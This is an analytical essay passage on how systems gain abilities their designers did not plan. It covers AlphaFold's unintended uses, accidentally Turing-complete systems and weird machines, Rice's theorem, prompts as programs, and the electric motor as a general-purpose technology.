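A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from a 20-letter alphabet. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shape from the string. The model also receives an alignment, a list of related sequences lined up position by position. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one often comes with a compensating change at the other, so the alignment contains clues about which parts of the chain are close together. The model can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates.

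DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that the public Protein Data Bank had released by April 2018, and on the model's own confident predictions for other sequences. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores. In a blind competition in 2020, the model's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. The model also gives each residue (amino acid in the chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100.

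Jumper and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences. The model was much weaker on proteins whose shape comes mainly from contact with other kinds of protein, and the researchers expected "a future system" to predict complexes made of such proteins.

### Two proteins entered as one

The existing system could already predict many of those complexes. DeepMind's software accepted one chain at a time, but *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to use it on a pair of proteins. The first was to join the two sequences with a linker made of glycine, the simplest amino acid, and the model often put both proteins in the right places. Shortly afterwards, Minkyung Baek found that changing the residue numbers also worked, without a linker. If the first protein ends at residue 150 and the second starts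 at 351, the network treats them as distant parts of one chain.

Bryant, Pozzati and Elofsson (2022), in *Improved prediction of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold2*, tested the numbering trick on 1,481 pairs of proteins with known joint structures. They counted a prediction as acceptable if it scored at least 0.23 on DockQ, a 0-to-1 measure of how well two proteins fit together.

| Method | Acceptable predictions |
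|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold, a similar network, with a numbering gap | 9.6% |
| GRAMM, which fits rigid shapes together | 21.4% |
| MDockPP, another docking program | 24.2% |
| Docking based on known complexes | 35.1% |
| AlphaFold 2, standard alignments | 45.0% |
| AlphaFold 2, with paired alignments added | 57.8% |
| The same, choosing the most promising of five runs | 61.7% |
| AlphaFold-Multimer, retrained on complexes | 72.2% |

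The docking programs did much worse even though Bryant and colleagues gave them each protein in the exact shape it takes when bound. The network's success also depended on how its input was prepared. Each row of a paired alignment combines the two proteins' sequences from the same species, which lets the network detect changes in one protein that accompany changes in the other. Adding these rows to the input raised the success rate by almost 13 percentage points without changing the network's weights, so elicitation matters for narrow models too.

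The last row of the table overstates AlphaFold-Multimer's performance, because its training data overlapped with the test. In DeepMind's paper *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer*, Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) compared the models on recent complexes with little resemblance to known structures. When the two proteins were different, the retrained model succeeded in 67% of cases and the original model with a linker in 42%. When they were copies of the same protein, the figures were 69% and 64%. So the original network already had most of the ability for identical proteins and well over half of it for different ones. Evans and colleagues called its generalisation "surprising". Less than three months earlier, DeepMind had described predicting complexes as a task for a future system.

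With hindsight, the training data explains a lot of this. Many structures in the Protein Data Bank show proteins bound to other molecules. DeepMind trained the network on single chains from these structures, but each chain kept the shape it had when bound, so predicting it well meant allowing for binding partners missing from the input. Jumper and colleagues had noticed signs of this when the model correctly folded some proteins that need a haem group (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin) to hold their shape, although the input did not include one. Entering a second chain supplies a partner that the training examples had left out.

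The linker also works for peptides, short chains that often have no fixed shape until they bind to a protein. In *Harnessing protein folding neural networks for peptide–protein docking*, Tsaban, Varga and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a peptide binding to a protein resembles the last step of folding, when a missing piece fits into place. On 12 complexes where the peptide contained a known binding pattern, AlphaFold 2 placed 75% of the peptides within 1.5 ångströms of the right position. On a broader set of 96 complexes, it placed almost half within 2.5 ångströms. These figures are generous because the researchers made ten predictions for each complex and scored the one closest to the true structure. A biologist with a new peptide would find it harder to identify the best prediction, but the model's confidence score helps, and some failures are obvious because the linker leaves the peptide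 in empty space, away from the protein.

Tsaban and colleagues also tried the linker with RoseTTAFold, which has the same purpose as AlphaFold 2 and borrows many of its ideas. The method failed because RoseTTAFold tried to fold the linker into a compact structure. According to the researchers, AlphaFold 2 had learned to recognise shapeless stretches of protein because DeepMind had left them in its training data, whereas RoseTTAFold had not been trained to recognise them. A buyer could not have told from the two models' stated purposes which one could dock peptides.

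People were still extending these tricks four years later. Chojnowski (2025) reports in *gapTrick* that AlphaFold 3, a successor that accepts several chains, often fails on complexes that are weak or depend on a molecule missing from the input. His method improves predictions for these complexes by giving AlphaFold 2 a rough template of the whole complex.

### Other uses of the confidence score

DeepMind added the confidence score to show users which parts of a prediction to trust. The score also turned out to be good at detecting disordered regions, the parts of many proteins that have no fixed shape. By one estimate, these regions contain between 37% and 50% of the residues in human proteins. A disordered region has no single correct structure to predict, so it makes sense for the network to give it a low confidence score.

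Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, tested AlphaFold 2's confidence score on a standard benchmark for disorder prediction. The score reached an AUC of 0.897, which means that if someone picks one disordered and one ordered residue at random, the disordered one has the lower confidence about 90% of the time. This was competitive with the best specialised program. DeepMind did train another AlphaFold 2 output for a closely related task, predicting which residues will be visible in an experimental structure. That output reached 0.921, so training for the task added fairly little. Akdel, Pires and colleagues (2022), structural biologists outside DeepMind, found in *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* that the confidence score beat IUPred2, a commonly used disorder predictor.

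A low score doesn't prove disorder, though. The score can also be low because the alignment contains few sequences, or because a region takes its shape only when bound to another protein.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, used the network to rank candidate structures produced by other means. They interpret its success as evidence that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, which assigns every possible shape a number that is lower for more stable shapes. A real protein settles into a low-energy shape without using an alignment. On their account, AlphaFold needs the alignment mainly to find roughly the right shape among an enormous number of possibilities, and can then evaluate the details without one.

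AlphaFold may have learned some physics as a by-product of predicting protein structures, but probably only part of it. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) tested the model on LC8, a protein that binds to many others. AlphaFold predicted well which proteins would bind, and its scores correlated with how tightly they bound. The researchers concluded that it has learned an energy function, but one that is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near the most stable shapes. They also found that such correlations can vanish when an evaluator pools different kinds of binding, because each kind follows its own trend. Someone who tested only a mixed collection could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

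### A second shape for the same protein

AlphaFold 2 normally returns one structure, but many proteins switch between two or more. A transporter, for example, carries molecules across a cell membrane by opening first to one side and then to the other. In *Sampling alternative conformational states of transporters and receptors with AlphaFold2*, del Alamo, Sala and colleagues (2022) tried to get both shapes by giving the network less information. They cut the number of related sequences from the standard maximum of 5,120 to as few as 16, chosen at random, and generated 50 structures for each number of sequences they tested.

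Researchers tested AlphaFold 2 on eight membrane proteins whose structures had all been published after its training data was collected. With full sequence alignments, its predictions for each protein were nearly identical to one another. With fewer sequences in the alignments, a method the researchers called a "hack", AlphaFold 2 found both known shapes of all eight proteins, scoring at least 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, although one protein also needed templates. Smaller alignments also produced more misfolded structures, and the best size varied by protein.

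Other groups have found less random ways to weaken the alignment. Kalakoti and Wallner (2025), in *AFsample2 predicts multiple conformations and ensembles with AlphaFold2*, hid some of its columns, which noticeably improved predictions of the second shape for 11 of 16 transporters and 9 of 23 other proteins. Weakening the alignment may not be necessary. *Predicting the alternative conformation of a known protein structure* reports that, even with a full alignment, the distances AlphaFold 2 predicts between residues contain information about the second shape. In that case, users missed the ability because the software turns those distances into a single structure.

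The main dispute is whether the network infers the second shape or has memorised it. The dispute centres on fold-switching proteins, which rebuild part of their structure instead of just moving it, for example by turning a coil into a flat sheet. In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023) sorted the related sequences into clusters and ran the model on each cluster separately. This produced both shapes for a few fold-switching proteins. They proposed that different relatives carry evolutionary clues to different shapes, which clustering separates.

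*Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* (Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2024) replied that the original work lacked an essential control. Randomly chosen sequences worked better than clusters, which is hard to explain if the clusters matter. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test, which combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold. The success rate was only 35%, even though these fold-switching proteins were probably in the training data, and the researchers attribute some of the successes to memorization. A 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, adds a test with CFold, a separately trained network of the same kind. CFold generated 1,200 structures from 12 of the original clusters,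 and none matched the experiments.

I think the critics are more convincing about fold-switching proteins. Their evidence doesn't apply to del Alamo and colleagues' transporters, because the model can't have memorised structures published after its training (though its training data may have included those of distant relatives). Transporters mostly move parts that keep their local structure, which is probably easier to predict too. Memorisation can also hide an ability. When del Alamo and colleagues tested three transporters that each had one shape in the training data, the model mostly returned that shape, even when the alignment contained few sequences.

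Memorised structures can still be useful. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* (Lee, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to rely more on structures the network has learned than on clues in the alignment. It outperformed the other methods compared in the paper. Recall may be good enough for a biologist studying a known protein, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the service will work on new proteins.

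AlphaFold is also weak at predicting what happens when one letter of a protein's sequence changes, a task that sounds much easier. Such changes cause many inherited diseases. *Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes* states that the model cannot predict how a single mutation affects a protein's stability, and suggests that this is because the alignment for the altered sequence is almost identical to the original one. Yet Akdel and colleagues found that when they gave AlphaFold's structures to other programs that estimate the effects of mutations, the results were about as good as with experimental structures. A service that combines AlphaFold with such a program can therefore estimate effects that AlphaFold can't predict alone.

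### Running the network backwards

All these uses involve giving AlphaFold an input and reading the result. A program called BindCraft (2025) instead works backward from a desired result, using AlphaFold to design new proteins. These are usually binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

Like training, BindCraft uses gradients, which measure how a small change would affect an error, but it leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. In *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning*, a review that covers the method, the difference comes down to which quantity the gradient refers to:

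Training: θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

Design: x ← x − η ∂D/∂x

Here θ is the network's weights, L is its error on known structures and η is the step size. In the second line, x is the sequence of the new protein, and D is a "design loss" that falls as the predicted fit between the protein and its target improves. BindCraft starts with a random sequence, uses AlphaFold to predict how the resulting protein would sit against the target, changes the sequence slightly to reduce D, and repeats.

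BindCraft's developers reported that between 10% and 100% of their designs bound in the laboratory, depending on the target. Even at 10%, a laboratory that tests 22 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one binder, if the designs succeed or fail independently. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* describes a separate test by ordinary users, who wanted short peptides, a kind of molecule BindCraft was not built to design. They got working binders for two of the four sites they tried, but detected no binding for a third, an important target in cancer treatment.

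BindCraft uses AlphaFold-Multimer, which DeepMind trained on complexes, for the design step. It then checks the results with the single-chain AlphaFold 2. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* explains that this second network has never trained on complexes, so it provides a more independent check. BindCraft's quality control therefore relies on an ability to predict complexes that DeepMind's first paper left to a future system.

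### Attributes that doctors cannot see

Medical imaging models have also found information in images that experts did not know was there. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. It could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors looking at such photographs could not. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that identified patients' recorded race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, which radiologists cannot do. Differences in body mass or disease prevalence explained little of the result.

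The researchers trained these networks on labels for sex and race, so these are not quite discovered capabilities in the way AlphaFold's are. The results make it plausible that a network trained only to diagnose pneumonia has also learned some features that indicate a patient's race, especially if race is correlated with the diagnoses in its training data. They don't prove that such a network can identify race, and its developers would have no reason to check.

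The results also weaken one of the limits that seemed most dependable in the services picture, that a service cannot use information it does not receive. This is still true, but if a hospital removes names, ages and races from its records before sharing X-rays, the images may still reveal race. Developers can rely on this limit only if they know what their inputs contain, and in these two cases the best human experts did not know.

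### Near and far from the training task

A model's abilities can be near-domain or far-domain. A near-domain ability, such as docking a peptide for AlphaFold 2, uses the same kind of data as the training task and depends on regularities the model had to learn for that task. A far-domain ability needs regularities from somewhere else, and translating Finnish would be an example for AlphaFold 2. For a general model trained on much of the internet, there may be hardly any far-domain text tasks.

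By this standard, all of AlphaFold's unplanned uses were near-domain, because they concern the shapes of proteins and how those shapes fit together. Drexler's description of a service's competencies as "fuzzy, yet bounded" therefore fits AlphaFold much better than a translation service built on a general model. Nobody seems to have tested AlphaFold on route planning, but it's hard to see where the ability would come from. Even if a user encoded a street map as a string of amino acids, nothing in the Protein Data Bank would have taught the network to plan a route.

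However, that explanation doesn't depend much on Drexler's argument that optimisation removes unnecessary abilities. The network probably can't plan routes because its training data contained only proteins, and this would be true even if DeepMind had given it ten times as many weights as it needed. Specialist models seem to stay narrow because their data is narrow, and a developer can check that more easily than whether optimisation has removed everything unnecessary.

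Among abilities near a specialist model's domain, closeness to the training task is a poor guide to which ones the model will have. AlphaFold is bad at predicting the effect of changing one amino acid but very useful for designing new proteins from scratch, even though the first task seems closer to what it was trained to do. Evans and colleagues reported that AlphaFold-Multimer generally could not predict how antibodies bind, though it was trained on complexes. A developer can therefore say with some confidence which tasks are too far from the model's domain for it to do, but still has to test which nearby tasks it can do.

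There are only a few places to look for unplanned abilities in a narrow model. The unplanned uses of AlphaFold came from altering its sequences, residue numbers, alignments or templates, from reading its outputs in a new way, or from following gradients back to the input. A careful team could have listed those options in 2021 and tried each one, although RoseTTAFold's trouble with linkers suggests that the results would have been hard to predict. No team could list and try every prompt that a language model might receive.

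An ability close to a model's intended domain can still have very different consequences from the intended use. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, warned that people could invert a drug-discovery model's toxicity filter so that it favoured harmful molecules instead of rejecting them. Both uses rely on the same chemistry, so a description of the model's domain would not have revealed the danger. DeepMind could safely have said in 2021 that its protein models would never translate a contract. If it had also said that they could not help anyone design a new protein, it would have been wrong within four years.

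## What do accidentally programmable systems in computing show?

Unplanned capabilities appear both in trained models such as AlphaFold, whose weights nobody chose by hand, and in systems whose rules people wrote one by one. A feature of a programming language, a trading card game and the error handling of a common processor can each run any program, although their designers did not intend this. Researchers can prove exactly what these systems can do, which is rarely possible for a trained model.

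### A computer made from one instruction

The usual standard for "any program" is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has an endless tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. If the table has no entry for a combination, the machine stops.

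As far as anyone knows, Turing machines can carry out every procedure that any computer can, though often very slowly. Some are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine whose rules are written on their tape. A system is Turing complete if it "can do anything a Turing machine can do", as Moore puts it in *Proof Pearl*. Real devices have limited memory, so the term describes what a system could do with unlimited memory.

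A system can meet this standard with very few features. In *mov is Turing-complete*, Dolan (2013) used a single instruction, mov, from the x86 processors found in most personal computers. Mov copies a value from one place to another and has no built-in way to compare two values or choose between two actions.

Memory works like a row of numbered boxes, and mov can write to a box whose number is itself a stored value. To check whether two numbers are equal, a program writes 0 in the box with the first number, writes 1 in the box with the second, and then looks in the first box again:

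| Step | Comparing 7 with 7 | Comparing 7 with 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 0 in the first number's box | Box 7 holds 0 | Box 7 holds 0 |
| Write 1 in the second number's box | Box 7 holds 1 | Box 9 holds 1 |
| Read the first number's box | 1, so they are equal | 0, so they differ |

The program can then use this result, r, to choose between two values, X and Y. It puts X in box 100 and Y in box 101, then reads box 100 + r, which holds Y if the numbers were equal and X if they were not. The instruction allows a small offset like this when it looks up a box.

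To simulate a Turing machine, Dolan stored the tape and the table of rules in memory and wrote a fixed sequence of mov instructions that tries one rule. The sequence writes the new symbol if the rule matches the symbol on the tape, and otherwise writes the old symbol back, so nothing changes. A single jump instruction at the end sends the processor back to the beginning to try the next rule. A 2016 blog post, also titled *mov Is Turing-complete*, points to a working compiler that turns programs into mov instructions.

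### Templates, trading cards and page faults

A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. In the programming language C++, templates let a programmer write a piece of code once and have the compiler produce versions for different types of data. In 1994 Erwin Unruh circulated a short program that made the compiler list prime numbers in its error messages. The method depends on templates that refer to themselves. For example, a programmer can define power(X, Y) as X times power(X, Y − 1), and power(X, 0) as 1. To calculate power(5, 3), the compiler must first calculate power(5, 2), and so on down to power(5, 0). It gets the answer, 125, before the program runs.

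Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates are Turing Complete* shows how to write the states, tape and rules of any Turing machine as templates. The proof is only a sketch, because nobody had formally defined how templates behave, but the example machine ran in a real compiler. This accidental capability was also useful to scientific programmers, who had found that convenient ways of handling arrays in C++ ran 3 to 20 times slower than low-level code. They solved much of this problem by making templates generate specialised code during compilation, as Veldhuizen explains in *C++ Templates as Partial Evaluation*.

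*Magic: The Gathering* is a card game with more than 20,000 cards. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) builds a universal Turing machine out of a two-player game. Each creature is a cell of the tape. Its type stands for the symbol in that cell, and its strength shows how far the cell is from the head. One card creates a Zombie whenever a Cleric dies, and other cards let a player change the words printed on it. Once edited, this card might create a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which stands for the rule "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left". The machine has 18 symbols and two states, so it needs 36 of these edited cards.

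Each step begins with a spell that weakens every creature and kills only the one at the head's position. Its death triggers the matching rule, which creates a new creature, and further spells adjust the strengths of the others so that they again show the right distances. An earlier version from 2012 needed four players and failed if anyone declined an optional effect. In the 2019 version all the effects are compulsory, so neither player has any decisions to make once they have set up the cards. The first player wins if the Turing machine stops, and the game is a draw if it runs forever. A player could do all this with a tournament-legal 60-card deck. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) adds a more recent trading card game to the known cases.

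A processor's handling of memory errors can also be used to compute. When a program tries to use memory that isn't available, the processor raises a page fault. It looks in tables to find the code that should handle the fault, and saves information about what it was doing. In *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, Bangert, Bratus and colleagues (2013) set up the tables so that the handling code was itself unavailable, which caused another fault, and so on. Each fault also lowers a stored number by one, and if the number was already zero, a different kind of fault follows. Subtracting one and then taking one of two paths is enough for general computation. As a demonstration, they ran the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, and used ordinary code only to display the results.

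During the page-fault computation, the processor never completes an instruction. The owner of a computer gains nothing from the computation, because the processor could already run any program in the normal way. But anyone who relied on a record of completed instructions to work out what the computer was doing would miss it. The software tools that imitate this kind of processor also failed to reproduce the computation. Bangert and colleagues suspect that the tools' developers had tested them mainly on popular operating systems, which never use the feature in this way.

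The designers of these systems knew every rule but had not worked out what the rules could do in combination. To be programmable, a system needs somewhere to keep a growing record and rules that repeatedly use the record to determine what happens next. Many systems that people build for other reasons have both.

Turing completeness is a crude measure of what a system can do, because it concerns only which answers the system could eventually compute from its input. Bratus and Bangert (2013) wished for a finer measure in *Page Fault Liberation Army*. A game of *Magic* could in principle calculate someone's income tax over a huge number of turns, but it couldn't look up their salary or file the return. Drexler's limits on what information a service receives therefore still hold for a Turing-complete system.

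### Weird machines

Security researchers use the term "weird machine" for an unexpected programmable system inside another system. According to *What are Weird Machines?*, the term comes from a 2009 talk. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) argued that an attack on software is itself a program, written as carefully chosen input, that runs on a machine the software's developers did not know they had built. A working attack proves that this machine exists.

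Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, made the idea precise. The starting point is the machine that the developers have in mind, which Dullien calls the intended finite-state machine. It has a list of states and a function δ that gives the next state for each state and input:

next state = δ(current state, input)

This machine exists only as an idea, so programmers write software that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. The computer has many more possible states than the intended machine, and Dullien sorts them into three groups:

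Q_cpu = Q_sane ∪ Q_trans ∪ Q_weird

Each sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Transitory states occur while the computer moves from one sane state to another. All other states are weird states, which have no intended meaning.

Suppose a traffic light's software stores the colour as a number in two bits, with 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for amber. Two bits can also hold a 3, which doesn't stand for any colour. A programming mistake or a hardware fault might put a 3 there, and what happens next depends on details that nobody thought important. If the code says "after red, green; after green, amber; otherwise, red", the light recovers at the next change. If the code instead adds 1 at each change and returns to 0 when the result is exactly 3, it goes from 3 to 4, which needs a third bit, and that bit might control the pedestrian signal.

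In a sane state, an input can only move the software to another state that the developers intended. In a weird state, the same code operates on data it was not written for, so each input may have an effect that nobody designed. Somebody who works out these effects can combine inputs as a programmer combines instructions. Nobody knows in advance what these instructions are or what they can do together. Dullien adds that even experts routinely misjudge which faults are harmless, and gives several cases in which somebody exploited a fault that much of the field had been confident was unexploitable.

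Templates, *Magic* and page faults do not quite fit this definition, because nothing in them goes wrong. Bangert and colleagues say that their result is neither a vulnerability in the processor nor an attack on it. The term therefore covers both faults that open up new states and legitimate features that combine in unexpected ways. A translation service that starts translating Kalamang because a customer pasted in a word list is more like the second case, because the network is processing text as it always does.

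The formal definition is also hard to apply to such a service. Dullien points out that identifying a flaw requires knowing what flawless software would have done. Developers can write that down in full for a password system, but for a translation service built on a general model they usually have only a few sentences about its intended use, far too little to classify everything the model might do as intended or weird.

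### What Rice's theorem rules out

A regulator might like a tool that could read any program and report whether it can, say, plan a route. No such tool can exist. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For any such property P, there is no procedure D that always finishes and that satisfies, for every program M,

D(M) = yes if and only if M has P

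The proof uses Turing's earlier result that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. (If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.) Now suppose that D could detect route planning. Take any program M, and write a new program that first runs M, ignores the result, and then plans whatever route the user asks for. The new program plans routes if M stops and never produces anything if M doesn't. Applying D to the new program would therefore show whether M stops, and since M can be any program, this contradicts Turing's result.

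The same reasoning applies to any Turing-complete system. In *Magic*, no procedure can always tell who will win, even when neither player has any choices left. Churchill and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can always decide whether two strategies are equivalent.

But the theorem only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A checker that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be very useful, and people can prove things about particular programs. Researchers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct. Dullien's paper contains a smaller example.

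Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Nobody should be able to retrieve a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien wrote two versions and imagined an attacker who could change any single bit of memory, apart from a few protected cells, at any moment. The version that kept its data in linked lists, where each entry records the location of the next, was vulnerable. For the version that used a plain array, Dullien proved that changing the bit helps the attacker no more than sending at most 10,000 extra messages. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, so 10,000 extra guesses would find a particular one about 0.0002% of the time. Both versions do the same job, so a description of that job would not have shown which one was safe.

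Another way around Rice's theorem is to use a less powerful language, and the change can be small. In Dolan's construction, without the jump at the end, a list of mov instructions always finishes, so it's trivial to decide whether it will stop, but it can no longer simulate every Turing machine.

A limit on how deeply templates nest can guarantee that a computation ends without guaranteeing that it ends soon. The C++ standards committee allowed compilers to stop past a certain depth, and recommended that they support at least 17 levels. Veldhuizen then wrote a program of about a dozen lines that stays within 17 levels but requires 5^17 templates, or about 763 billion.

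An AI service also has limits, since by definition it delivers bounded results in bounded time. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to it. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that accepts up to 100,000 of them has roughly 10^500,000 possible prompts. A tester could try them all in principle, but in practice there are too many. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a universal checker for software, but it doesn't show that nobody can establish what one particular service is unable to do.

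### Accepting only simple inputs

*Exploit Programming* also describes language-theoretic security, which treats a program's valid inputs as a language, in the mathematical sense of a set of strings. In this approach, developers define that language exactly, keep it as simple as the job allows, and reject any other input before the rest of the program processes it.

Languages differ in how much computing it takes to recognise them. A program can check a date such as 2026-12-05 with a small, fixed amount of memory, but checking that the brackets in a formula match takes memory that grows with the depth of nesting. The most complex inputs are programs in their own right. This complexity matters when two programs exchange messages, because both have to interpret each message in the same way. For simple languages, a procedure can check whether both programs accept exactly the same messages. Bratus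 and colleagues stress that beyond a certain level of complexity this problem becomes undecidable, so no amount of programming effort will solve it in general. They therefore want to rethink a traditional principle of internet engineering, that software should be liberal in what it accepts.

A hoax from the early days of email illustrates the danger. It warned people that just reading a certain message would harm their computer. Experts laughed because email was plain text and couldn't do this. A few years later, email programs began to accept web formatting and active code, which made the input language more powerful, and the experts had to start giving much the same warning themselves.

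For some AI services this remedy works extremely well. If a service sorts emails using five yes/no boxes on a form, it has only 32 possible inputs. Its developers can test all of them, and it hardly matters what else the model inside could do. A translation service can't accept so little. The simplest input language that serves its purpose is all of written Finnish, which includes instructions, puzzles and descriptions of algorithms. A letter that asks its reader to solve an equation is a perfectly good thing to translate. Restricting inputs is therefore most effective for jobs that need little language, and those are also the jobs that least need a general model. (Developers can restrict outputs too, which is a separate matter.)

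### Prompts as programs

A language model's prompt resembles the tape of a universal Turing machine because both let a fixed device take on a new task. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that there is a single transformer of finite size that, like a universal Turing machine, can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the function's input, which can be any length.

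The transformer has a vocabulary of 23 tokens. Its prompt is a list of simple instructions for a machine with two tapes, such as "move left on tape A", "write 1" or "jump to another instruction if this cell holds 0". The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and writes a record of each step as output. It has no other memory of the tapes, so it works out what is in the current cell by looking back through this record. Qiu and colleagues point out that without writing out their steps, transformers of this type can't even compute parity, the same kind of rule that was too hard for the small transformers that had to answer in one pass.

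The construction is also fairly efficient. If a Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs at most on the order of t log t tokens. For a million steps, that is about 20 million tokens, times a constant that depends on the task.

The proof depends on several idealisations. The researchers designed the weights themselves instead of training the model. Its attention goes entirely to the best-matching earlier tokens, whereas real models spread theirs more widely, and it always outputs the highest-scoring token. The arithmetic is exact, or at least gains precision as the text gets longer. Most importantly, there is no limit on how much the transformer can write. The result therefore shows that a transformer can be fully programmable through its prompt, but not that training has ever produced one that is.

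Small errors would compound in a trained model, as they do in any long task. Even with 99.99% accuracy per step, its chance of completing a million steps correctly would be about 4 in 10^44. Many services can do general computation much more easily, because their scaffold lets the model write a program and run it on an ordinary computer. Such a service can run any program that fits within its time and memory limits, and showing this doesn't require a theorem about transformers.

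### Running any program and knowing how

Accidentally programmable systems are quite strong evidence that a designer's purpose does not limit what a system, including an AI service, can do. The designers of *Magic* wanted an entertaining game and the designers of templates wanted reusable code, but neither intention limited what the rules allowed. Similarly, a company that intends its service only for translation does not remove the model's other capabilities by doing so.

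The analogy is a weaker guide to what a model's unplanned abilities are like. With the cards set up correctly, the *Magic* computer gives the right result every time, and anyone with the rulebook can check in advance that it will. But nobody could have deduced from Veo 3's design how often it would solve a maze. Researchers had to estimate this by experiment, and their estimates may not hold for different mazes or a later version.

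The most important difference between these systems and trained models is who supplies the knowledge. Unruh had to know how to find prime numbers before he could make a compiler do it, and so does anyone who programs a card game or a page-fault handler have to know the method first, because these systems can carry out any method but come with none. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made a model much better at arithmetic. Those words contain no arithmetic, so the user didn't have to supply knowledge the model already had.

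Drexler was talking about competence when he called generality "a challenge, not a default." The remark would look wrong if applied to programmability, which designers seem to produce without trying, but Turing completeness provides no competence. A Turing-complete card game is not a threat, because any harmful program it could run would have to come from someone who already knew how to write it, and that person would surely use a computer instead. A general model, however, may give users a result they could not have produced or even described in detail themselves.

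## How are the uses of general-purpose technologies found after they are made?

Steam engines, electric motors and computer chips turned out to have far more uses than their inventors could have listed. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the idea in 1995, defined them as technologies that firms use in many parts of the economy, that keep improving for a long time, and that lead the industries adopting them to make further inventions.

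Because of the last mark, users do much of the discovering. A chip maker knows how fast its chip is, but it relies on a hearing-aid maker to know what is wrong with hearing aids. Better chips make the hearing-aid maker's own research more productive, and if that research succeeds, the chip maker gets a bigger market and a reason to improve the chip again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe most of these technologies as opening up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999).

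### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Devine had already told much of the story in detail in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

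American factories began using electric motors in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some factories started to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Putting a separate motor on every machine became the most common method only around the 1920s. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

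In its early sales pitch, one manufacturer of electrical equipment promised to cut customers' coal bills by 20% to 60%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 60% saving on coal would have reduced total costs by less than 2%. An engineer at the same company later said that customers had found other savings that nobody had promised them.

Most of these came from rearranging the factory. With a motor on each machine, owners could put the machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where the shafts had been, and extend a building without stopping production. In reports summarised in 1901, manufacturers often said that output had risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. If output rises by 25%, the cost of those three things per product falls by a fifth.

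Most factories took decades to get these benefits. Owners were reluctant to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked, and toolmakers were still designing their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors. According to David and Wright, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, but motors were probably not the only one. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour much more expensive, and David and Wright give this about as much weight as electrification.

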